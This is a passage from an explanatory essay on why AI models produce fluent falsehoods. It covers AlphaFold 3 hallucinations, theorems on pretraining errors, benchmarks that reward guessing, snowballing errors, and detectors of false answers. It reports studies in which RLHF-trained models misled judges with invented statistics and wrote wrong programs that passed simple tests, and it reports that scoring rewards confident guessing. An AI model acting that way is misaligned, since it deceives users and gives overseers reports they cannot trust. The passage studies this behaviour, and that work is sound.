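They also changed how the program chooses among the structures it generates. In most of their tests, it made 25 candidates and picked one by a score. The score favours candidates with more exposed surface, because disordered regions tend to be loose and open, and penalises those with overlapping atoms.

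Finally, a separate part of the network gives each atom a confidence score, called pLDDT, from 0 to 100. The team trained this part to predict how far a finished structure would differ from the one found by experiment. False folds typically get very low scores, even where the ribbons are missing. According to *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, from the European biological data centre EMBL-EBI, such hallucinations are quite rare and usually score well below 50, but they may form a helix, a shape common in real proteins. A low score is then the main sign that the structure is false.

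### Testing the warning signs

In *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3*, Mehdiabadi, Del Conte and colleagues (2025) tested how well these signs work. They compared 68 programs on proteins whose disordered regions were not yet publicly documented when developers built the programs. One test set contained 319 proteins. The researchers made two detectors of disorder from AlphaFold 3's output. One used low confidence as the sign of disorder, and the other used how exposed each part of the chain was in the predicted structure.

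Mehdiabadi and colleagues measured each detector's AUROC, which in this test is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen disordered amino acid a higher disorder score than a randomly chosen ordered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Exposure in AlphaFold 3's predicted structures scored 0.947, compared with 0.950 for AlphaFold 2's, which was not a statistically significant difference. AlphaFold 3's confidence score did worse than exposure and ranked thirteenth, slightly below AlphaFold 2's confidence score, which ranked eleventh. When they looked at the structures, they saw that AlphaFold 3 often gave higher confidence to regions where AlphaFold 2's confidence had been low.

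AlphaFold 3's predicted structures therefore carry information about disorder, and on this test they carried more than the score meant to be the main warning. The test was relatively easy because it left out the 38% of amino acids whose status was doubtful. On another set that kept almost all of them, no detector based on AlphaFold ranked in the top ten. AUROC also compares amino acids one pair at a time, so it doesn't measure how many folds are false.

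Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) report a more alarming figure in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*. They ran AlphaFold 3 on 72 largely disordered proteins and classified 22% of the amino acids as hallucinations. But they judged only the confidence score, counting an amino acid as ordered if it scored above 70 and comparing that label with a database of experiments. Their 22% therefore includes amino acids that were ordered in reality but had low scores, which is the opposite of inventing structure.

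They put another 10% in a separate category because these amino acids can change between disorder and order, for example when the protein binds to another molecule. A fold predicted there with high confidence may be real under different conditions, so the 22% is not an estimate of how often AlphaFold 3 draws false folds. The study does show that AlphaFold 3's confidence score can be high where experiments have found disorder, so a reader who relies on the score alone will miss some errors.

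### Reliability of the workflow

AlphaFold 3 is one of two main examples in *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf 2026). Charles Rathkopf, a philosopher at Forschungszentrum Jülich, asks how scientists can learn anything from programs that will always make some errors of this kind. He uses "hallucination" for an unintended misrepresentation that a model introduces through its own generative activity. "Confabulation" is broader because it also covers a chatbot repeating a mistake from its training texts.

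Rathkopf says generative models often produce outputs that are "locally plausible yet globally flawed". Local patterns recur constantly in the training data, while relations between distant parts are subtler and harder to learn. AlphaFold 3's training fits this description. The model came within 3% of its peak accuracy on structure within single molecules in the first 20,000 steps, but took more than 60,000 steps to get that close on how two proteins fit together.

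His other main example is SEEDS, a program that generates maps of the world's weather from a few conventional forecasts. The temperature of a layer of air and the heights at which given pressures occur depend on each other. A generated map could contain a temperature and a height that are each reasonable but cannot occur together. Someone who checked each number separately would miss the error, but a meteorologist who compared them could detect it.

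Rathkopf mentions that language models can write coherent sentences that add up to an incoherent argument. Many false answers may have this flaw, but others don't. The false answer about Callisto's orbit, for instance, was plausible in its parts and consistent as a whole.

Rathkopf's main conclusion is that scientists should judge the reliability of the whole workflow around a generative model instead of the model alone. In AlphaFold 3, the workflow includes the selection among candidate structures and the confidence scores. The part of the network that estimates confidence learned a different task from the part that generates the structure, so it can detect errors that the generating part still makes. The penalty for overlapping atoms comes from chemistry, and the preference for exposed surface comes from what biologists already knew about disordered regions. A biologist who uses the whole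 workflow can draw reliable conclusions even if some of the generated structures contain false folds.

This is convincing if someone has measured how well the checks work. Rathkopf agrees that a confidence score helps only if it tracks accuracy, and he cites the AlphaFold team's own tests. In the 2025 comparison, though, AlphaFold 3's confidence score was a somewhat weaker guide to disorder than how exposed a region is in its predicted structures.

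The weather program, SEEDS, needs a different workflow because nobody can test every map for every possible inconsistency. It typically generates 512 maps, and forecasters use all of them to estimate how likely rain or a heatwave is. A few impossible maps do little damage if they do not all err in the same direction. The developers also compared the probabilities with past weather that they had kept out of the training data.

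Rathkopf argues that a model's past accuracy is a reason to expect future accuracy only when the new cases resemble the tested ones, and that judging the resemblance takes knowledge of the subject. The same limit applies to a chatbot's base rate of correct answers.

Filtering also takes knowledge. AlphaFold's designers knew that disordered regions are loose and exposed before they wrote a rule that favours exposed surface. Rathkopf thinks that without such knowledge, scientists may be unable to build a reliable workflow around a generative model. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often lack that knowledge too, even when an expert could spot the error at once.

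## Why do language models state falsehoods as fluently as facts?

A language model learns how to write and what is true from the same texts, but those texts contain far more evidence about writing. Every biography shows how sentences work and how biographies sound, while the birthday of a little-known person may appear in only one obituary. A model can therefore learn to write a fluent sentence about somebody's birthday without learning the date.

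The gap between fluency and accuracy first appears in pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict existing text. Later training can narrow this gap, but it can also make false answers more convincing.

### Plausible errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", while the real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". Someone who knew only that Kalai was a computer scientist would have no reason to prefer the real title. The researchers also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the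 right season.

Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by imagining a program that learns from labelled examples to sort statements into valid and erroneous ones. It can learn to reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?" because the examples share the patterns of English spelling. But no pattern connects people's names with their birthdays, so the program cannot tell whether an unfamiliar person's birthday is right. A language model has the same difficulty when it writes. It rarely misspells words but often gets obscure birthdays wrong, so the sentences that give the wrong dates are usually spelled correctly.

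Older models also made grammatical mistakes. Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the two words before it. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model had to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after seeing only "out of". Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, note that early models' false statements were easier to detect because the text was often nonsensical. Larger models learned to match the pronouns because such sentences are common, but this did not teach them individual facts such as a person's birthday.

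### Writing is at least as hard as sorting

Kalai and colleagues turn the comparison with sorting into a theorem. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of erroneous ones, all of them plausible, and suppose that the training text contains no errors at all. Half of the statements in the sorting test come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. The language model itself can do the sorting if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

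rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gave these statements too little probability could improve its predictions simply by scaling up their probabilities.

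The proof covers the two mistakes a sorter can make. If the sorter accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, and so will sometimes write it. If the sorter rejects valid statements, the model must give each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total is at most |V|/|E|. But these statements make up a certain share of real text. When δ is small, the model must give about that share of its probability to the statements the sorter rejects, and whatever the valid ones do not receive goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the test contains only one kind of statement.

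Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. One date is right and 364 are errors. Since 1/365 is less than 1/364, the sorter rejects every date, including the right one, so it gets half the test wrong. Here δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

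The statements in this example differ only in the date, so the theorem describes errors that remain even when a model makes no mistakes in its wording.

### Facts that appear once

How often a model will face such a question depends on how many facts are missing from its training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimated this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large collection are about people whose birthdays appear there only once, then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are not in the collection. A model might memorise every birthday in the collection and still have to guess the missing ones.

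The 2025 version of the theorem allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know". It applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate is no lower than the share of facts seen once, minus δ and two corrections. For N training statements and 364 wrong dates, the corrections are 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. If N is 100 million, they add up to about 2 percentage points, so a share of 20% implies an error rate of at least 18% when δ is zero. If N is only 10,000, the second correction alone is about 90 points, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for that 20% share.

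These results apply to a model that has only been through pretraining and is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that all language models must hallucinate. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. But a model is pretrained to imitate human text, and such a program would do that poorly. Developers who want a model to admit ignorance have to teach it to do so after pretraining.

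### Tests that reward guessing

Developers compare their models on standard tests, and Kalai and colleagues argue that most of these tests discourage the answer "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model can answer 60 of the 100 questions correctly, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a one-in-four chance of being right. If it replies "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets 10 more right on average and scores 70. The other 30 guesses are false statements, but they do not lower its score.

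Kalai and colleagues would have the test state a confidence threshold, t, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if the chance of being right is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. The same model would get these average scores:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it admits ignorance | Score if it guesses |
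|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 9 | 60 | −200 |

This kind of marking also affects how guesses are worded. When a test question calls for a date, "September 30" can earn a point, while "sometime in autumn" probably earns none, even if the model's information supports only autumn. Training for high scores therefore favours specific guesses, worded like the model's well-founded answers. Web search reduces the number of guesses, but when a search finds nothing useful, the same marking still rewards a guess.

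The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that developers have an incentive to encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues did not compare a model trained on ordinary tests with one trained on tests that penalize wrong answers. Developers also have a reason to discourage guessing, because customers dislike false answers.

### How an early error spreads

A model's own words become part of the text it continues, so after it states something false, the most probable continuation is often text that supports the false statement.

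*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and an older ChatGPT model on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The sets asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given university, and whether twelve listed flights connected two cities. These questions all take several steps to work out, but more than 95% of the time both models began with "Yes" or "No", which was often wrong, and explained afterwards.

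GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 was not prime and added that 13 × 745 = 9,677, though the product is 9,685. Asked in a separate conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, it correctly answered no. It also named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked about Hale alone, it gave his college as Bowdoin. When Zhang and colleagues presented each false claim from the models' explanations to the model that had made it, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

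A tendency to answer "No" could explain the results on prime numbers, where "No" was both the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to the check, but not the other results, where the original mistake was to answer "Yes". The models' overall scores, 17% for GPT-4 and 40% for ChatGPT, are less informative because every question within a set had the same correct answer, so a slight bias toward one answer could change the score a lot.

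Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. They made no mistakes about the senators, and at most 10% of their answers about primes and 30% of those about flights were wrong. But an error in an early step could still lead to errors in later ones. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

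Many newer models work through a problem before they answer, so they should be less likely to commit to an answer in the first word. The 2023 percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often this happens now. The experiment still shows why agreement between an answer and its explanation can be poor evidence that the answer is true. GPT-4 produced the false factors because it had already said the number was not prime, so its explanation would have agreed with the answer whether or not the answer was true.

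### Training on human ratings

After pretraining, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the model to score well with that program. The raters can reward only what looks right to them, so if they miss an error, training rewards the error along with the prose around it.

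Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge output produced before and after such training by two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. For each question, they had three minutes to decide which of two possible answers was right, using the passage and the model's argument. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

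The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. One learned from the judgements of people who had assessed similar arguments without a time limit. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, similar to those people tend to write when checking a program.

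After training, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, although it was hardly more often correct. They also accepted far more of the wrong answers:

| What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that unhurried judges accept | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers that Chatbot Arena visitors prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
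| Programs that pass two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated these figures only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it failed. The judges had not become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on the passages in both cases and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled the judges far less often. This suggests that the imperfect ratings caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

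The judges' comments help explain the change. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. In one case, it began by defending answer A and ended up defending B. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In one, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, which a judge cited as a reason to agree. Similarly, before training, the model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a judge wrote. After training, some passed every test the judges wrote.

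Inconsistency used to help readers spot a model's false answers, but training on human approval removed some of it. The designers of AlphaFold 3, by contrast, added a visible sign of unreliability by training their program to draw disordered regions as recognisable loops.

The effect may be larger or smaller for current chatbots. The models in this study were small even for 2024, and the judges had three minutes, which is too short to read a passage of several thousand words. Readers with time to finish the passage would probably catch more of the errors. But people who ask a chatbot a question often have less to check the answer against than these judges did.

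### How often current models guess

Developers can reduce guessing, and some have done so much more than others. The testing company Artificial Analysis tests models' factual knowledge in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or refused to answer. In the example of the 100 questions, the model that admitted ignorance would have a rate of 0% (0 out of 40), and the one that guessed would have a rate of 100% (30 out of 30).

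In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol. Despite Astra's high rate, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly. The rate measures what a model does when it lacks the right answer, not how often it lacks one.

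Someone reading an answer needs a different figure, the share of the model's answers that are true. For some models, this can be calculated from the net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. That is a guessing rate of nearly 70%, even higher than Astra's. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 got more questions right, but about 76% of its answers were true, compared with about 93% of Carbon's.

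A hallucination rate depends heavily on which questions are included in the denominator. Carbon's rate is 11% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, but 5% of all questions. Other companies may calculate their rates differently, and even one company's figure can change within hours. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and a few hours later as 2%.

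The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed. They wanted the tests that developers care about most to include such penalties, and this has begun to happen. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists the knowledge test among the nine used in the company's overall ranking of models. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had attributed that model's rise in the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations.

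Scores have also improved. When the test first appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Carbon's 54 comes from a newer version of the test, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on this version.

The hallucination rate does not measure whether a model's false answers look any different from its true ones.

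## Do false answers read differently from true ones?

A language model's false answers are usually about as fluent as its true ones. Researchers have found differences in length, vocabulary and narrative form, but most are small, and some reverse from one set of questions to the next. The highest scores for detecting false answers come largely from tests on falsehoods that researchers asked a model to write, which can differ from the mistakes a model makes when answering a question.

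### Where the false answers come from

Comparing true and false answers requires a labelled collection of both. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort such collections by how the errors got into them. In a natural collection, a model does an ordinary task and people mark its errors afterwards. In a semi-natural one, researchers make errors more likely, for example by asking the model about a document they have withheld from it. In a synthetic one, they create the errors directly, often by telling a model to write a false answer or alter a true one.

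The errors that readers encounter are natural ones, but labelled examples of these are scarce, a problem that *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes in machine translation. Synthetic errors are much easier to work with because researchers can make as many as they like and know exactly where each one is.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes a collection built by having models alter chosen passages of factual text. Several models scored the results, and the researchers kept only those with high scores. They also checked how fluent the altered text was, so the collection can't show how often false text is fluent.

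### Fluency

Researchers often measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. If the model gives the N pieces of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two pieces of a text, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen each piece from four equally likely options. Smooth, conventional prose has lower perplexity than garbled prose.

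Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, tested whether perplexity could identify errors that Qwen3.5-9B made on its own. The model answered about 1,500 questions from memory that each required combining several facts, and got 29% right. Perplexity distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.501. On three sets of simpler questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.465 to 0.567.

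This is weak evidence about prose style, because the researchers told the model to give only the final answer. In a reply of a few words, perplexity depends mostly on the probability the model assigns to a particular name or date.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines longer texts. The researchers had models write about scientific topics from Wikipedia and scored each text for factual accuracy. Some of the models had been through differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training text. Lower perplexity did not predict higher accuracy. The privately trained models often wrote smoother texts on average, but the other models got more facts right.

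In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found much the same in RAGTruth, a natural collection of responses that models wrote from supplied documents. They had a model compute the probability of each piece of these responses. The average probabilities in false and true responses differed by less than 1%, and the AUROC was 0.51.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports stronger signals for two small models that answered short factual questions. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.78 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.64 for Mistral 7B. Wrong answers also tended to be longer, and length alone had AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69. But the researchers counted refusals as false answers. A polite refusal is usually longer than a name or a date, so length may partly have separated refusals from answers. The same effect may have raised perplexity's AUROC for Llama, whose perplexity rose steeply with length.

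Longer answers can also be better ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models whose average answer lengths ranged from 72 to 150 words. Models with longer answers tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Both findings can hold, because a pattern across models need not hold within each one. A long answer is therefore not clearly a good or bad sign.

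### Narrative form and coherence

False answers could be just as fluent as true ones and still differ in kind, for instance by telling more of a story. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, looked for this in three collections of dialogue. They trained a program to recognise stories in Reddit posts and used the probability it gave each reply as a score from 0 to 1. False replies had the higher average score in all three collections:

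| Collection | False replies | True replies | Chance that a random false reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 | 65% |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 | 53% |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 | 64% |

The last column is calculated from the averages and standard deviations, assuming the scores are roughly bell-shaped. Guessing would give 50%. In HaluEval the difference nearly disappears, and it reverses among the most story-like replies. A quarter of the true replies scored above 0.768, but fewer than a quarter of the false ones did.

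Even the larger differences are weak evidence about current models. People wrote the FaithDial replies, and BEGIN mixes human replies with the output of GPT-2 and other early models. ChatGPT wrote the false replies in HaluEval, but it was asked to make them false.

The labels also don't reliably separate true replies from false ones. In FaithDial, they record whether a supplied text supports a reply, and an unsupported reply can still be true. Sui and colleagues counted every reply without a "hallucination" label as true, including those annotators had labelled generic or uncooperative. A reply such as "That's interesting!" is neither a story nor a factual claim, so replies like it could lower the average for the "true" group.

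Sui and colleagues also describe the false replies as more coherent, but their evidence for this is weak. They used another program to score coherence and tested whether more story-like replies were more coherent. The link was statistically significant, but with 65,287 observations even a trivial link can be. The pseudo R², a measure of how much narrative form helps to predict coherence, was 0.004, where 0 means no help at all. The test also compared coherence with narrative form rather than with truth, so even a strong link would not have shown directly that false replies are more coherent than true ones.

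False answers differ among themselves as well. *The Character of Confabulation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, borrows a distinction from a 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome or Alzheimer's disease. Spontaneous confabulations are confident, elaborate and coherent, whereas provoked ones are brief wrong answers to direct questions. To tell them apart in model output, the researchers measured three things:

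- how evenly the model spread its probabilities over possible next words, as a sign of confidence;
- how much the answer elaborated;
- how far the model's stated confidence differed from its actual confidence.

The study applied these measures to 200 outputs from a very small model answering trivia questions. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model attempted every question: 17% of its answers were right, 29% were spontaneous confabulations and 37% were provoked ones. With reasoning off, it refused 69% of the time and got 3% right. A reader who distrusted only elaborate answers would have missed more than half of the confabulations in the reasoning condition. The study classifies failures but does not test whether false answers read differently from true ones.

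Many longer answers are partly true and partly false. *HalluEntity* (2025) labels individual words and short phrases in 157 generated passages. A passage contains about 120 of these on average, and 15% are false. A score for the fluency or coherence of the whole passage cannot show which ones are false.

### Closeness to the question

Some detectors measure how close an answer stays to the question, assuming that false answers are more likely to stray from it. They use a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers. Because of how the encoder is trained, texts with related wording and subjects get similar lists. Each list defines a direction in space, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar the texts are. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

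For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) wanted false answers that carried no trace of an instruction to write something false, so one person with no expert knowledge answered 212 questions from memory. The questions covered nine areas, including programming, finance, medicine and law. Marín paired each false answer with a verified true one of similar length, so that length could not reveal which answer was false.

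For each pair, the detector picked the answer further from the question as the false one. Marín tried this with four encoders and compared the results with those for two sets of false answers that models had written on request:

| Who wrote the false answers | Pairs | False answer picked | Similarity of true and false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for HaluEval | 500 | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |
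| A person, from memory | 212 | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on request | 212 | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |

The detectors did better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the person's false answers did differ somewhat from the true ones. The detectors picked the false answer 88% of the time in subjects where questions are about how something works, but only 57% of the time in subjects where answers follow a fixed template, such as technical specifications.

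Marín's examples suggest why. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, the person described a process for correcting protein folding. This answer used vocabulary from a neighbouring part of biology, which moved it away from the question. Asked about GROUP BY, a command that combines rows in a database, the person said it divides a query among several computers. That is equally wrong, but it has the structure and vocabulary of a correct answer. An answer about an American retirement account included an invented flat 15% tax on withdrawals and used only ordinary financial terms.

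Marín also tried a natural language inference program, which classifies whether one text follows from another. It picked the person's false answer in only 57.5% of pairs. Both kinds of detector had an advantage over an ordinary reader, who usually has one answer and no true version to compare it with.

### Canberra and Sydney

An encoder places some false answers at least as close to the question as the true ones. Marín's example is the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is Canberra, but many people would say Sydney. Both are Australian cities that fit the same sentence and appear in similar kinds of text. The encoder learns from such similarities, so it places the two answers in nearly the same spot. Its training does not reward it for putting the capital closer to the question.

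Marín calls this a working hypothesis and offers no general proof. He tested it on TruthfulQA, a collection of 817 questions that each have a true answer and a false one based on a common misconception. If the hypothesis is right, detectors should do no better than guessing. Two did worse: the one that measures closeness to the question had an AUROC of 0.365, and the program that checks whether one text follows from another had 0.311. That program would rate a random true answer as more suspect than a random false one 69% of the time.

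The way people wrote the answers probably explains this. True answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more hedged than the misconceptions, which are short and firm. A classifier trained on the encoder's numbers reached 0.731, which Marín attributes to the same difference in style. Reversing the two failed detectors would also give respectable scores, but only on this collection. On the 212 pairs, the true answer was usually closer to the question, so the reversed detector would be wrong most of the time.

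These results come from a single author, and one English speaker wrote all 212 false answers in the main test. People also wrote the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, so neither test measures errors that a language model made unprompted.

Marín also ran smaller tests on model-written text. In ExpertQA, specialists had marked inaccurate claims in their own fields. A detector that compared the direction from question to answer with the usual direction for verified answers had an AUROC of about 0.70, while the inference program scored 0.45. But on biographies written by GPT-3, the inference program beat the detector by 0.13. Marín attributes this to the labels, which cover every wrong detail, including simple substitutions like Sydney for Canberra as well as invented content that strays from the subject.

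### Falsehoods made on request

Marín concludes from the gap between HaluEval and the person's answers that a detector scoring 95% on HaluEval is most likely picking up traces of the instruction to write something false. A chatbot that makes a mistake in ordinary use has received no such instruction, so its answer would lack those traces and the detector would do worse.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote its false answers on request, but they were about as hard for the detectors as the person's. Asking for false answers therefore does not always make them easy to detect. HaluEval was easy because its true and false answers differed so much in wording, with a similarity as low as 0.10 on one encoder. That difference may have more to do with how its makers produced and paired the answers than with the instruction to write false ones.

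Hussain and Kantarcioglu found the same weakness using a simple program that compares an answer's wording with that of the correct answer. The program had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. A reader could not use it, because it needs the correct answer, but its score shows that wording alone is almost enough to predict the labels. They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity while the model processes an answer. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers, but only 0.62 on answers that a model wrote freely to HaluEval's questions.

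Researchers in machine translation have had a similar dispute. *Fact over Fiction* recounts that in 2021 one group made false translations by corrupting good sentences and having a program rebuild them into fluent but wrong ones. In 2023 another group argued that real translation failures are fundamentally different. Some repeat themselves, and others are unrelated to the original sentence. A reader might notice those more easily than the fluent artificial errors, so artificial errors can also make detection look harder than it is.

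Training on artificial errors sometimes works too. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector for false statements in reviews of scientific papers, trained only on errors that a model had inserted. The researchers searched 1,161 real reviews and found 20 that contained false statements, and the detector flagged all 20. Its false-positive rate was 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms, so only around 7% of the reviews it flagged would have contained a real error. That could still help an editor who would otherwise have to check every review.

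When asked, a model can also produce false text that hardly differs from true text. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) started with answers people had posted on a Reddit science forum. A model then reversed a statement or replaced a term, for example by changing DNA to RNA. Human checkers kept an altered answer only if it was coherent and false, and rejected more than 40% in the final batch. This left 1,001 pairs, each made up of a person's true answer and a false version with a small change.

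The researchers then asked models to find the false answers. GPT-4o was right 67% of the time when it judged answers one by one. Its accuracy fell to 60% when it saw both versions side by side, where guessing gives 50%, even though the comparison should help if false text has a recognisable style. Gemma-3-12B, however, improved from 65% to 71% with side-by-side comparison.

Models also had to mark where the error was. When they marked the wrong place in answers with a replaced term, 61% of their choices had nothing to do with the actual error, and some were prominent technical terms. The models in this test are old, and current ones would probably do better because they have more scientific knowledge. That knowledge would help them identify a false statement about DNA, which is different from detecting that an answer reads like a false one. ReFACT also contains only errors that its makers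 judged subtle enough, so we can't use it to tell how subtle a model's own mistakes usually are.

### Classifiers trained on a model's own errors

Liu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that genuine errors leave detectable signs in the text. They trained several classifiers on labelled answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which had not been instructed to give wrong answers. The classifiers saw only the text of the question, the answer and, in one version of the test, a passage containing relevant facts. With the passage, they reached an AUROC in the low 0.90s on new questions from the three collections used in training.

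That high score does not mean that the false answers read differently. A classifier given the passage can check whether the answer appears there, and it can also learn which questions the model tends to get wrong. Even with the passage, Qwen gave wrong answers to 49% of the questions from one collection, 11% from another and 7% from the third. A classifier that ignored the answer and recognised only which collection the question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77.

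The classifiers learned more than that, but some of it did not carry over to new questions. On two collections of questions outside their training data, the largest classifier's score fell to the low 0.60s, lower than the scores of much simpler classifiers. Liu and colleagues think it had partly learned links between an answer's form and its correctness that held only in the original collections. Someone who knows how a particular model handles one kind of question could perhaps learn such links too, but would have to learn them again for another kind.

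## Was good writing ever a sign of truth, and why do readers still trust it?

When people did all the writing, good writing was a modest sign of truth. Most of what people read was true, and writing well about a subject usually took some knowledge and effort. Language models have weakened the link between good writing and both knowledge and effort, but readers who cannot check an answer still judge it partly by how it is written.

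### Statements that are easy to take in

Psychologists use "processing fluency" to mean how easy a statement feels to take in. The term describes the reader's experience rather than the prose, though well-written prose is usually easier to take in, and so is a repeated statement. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a 1977 experiment in which people heard forty statements and rated how likely each was to be true. In a later session they rated forty statements, half of them repeats from the first, and judged the repeats more likely to be true than the new ones.

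Other kinds of ease can have the same effect. In one experiment, people were more likely to believe statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the words stood out clearly from the background. In another, people found "Birds of a feather flock together" more convincing than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". The evidence is strongest for repetition. According to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, its effect is very robust, while experiments with visual contrast have had mixed results.

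Researchers have often treated this habit as a bias, but Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem to defend it. They consider only statements that a person has met before:

P(true|easy) = P(easy|true) × P(true) / [P(easy|true) × P(true) + P(easy|false) × P(false)]

They assume that true and false statements become equally easy to process once a person has met them. P(easy|true) then equals P(easy|false), so P(true|easy) equals P(true). If 90% of the statements a person has met are true, then 90% of those that feel easy are true, and the person is usually right to believe them.

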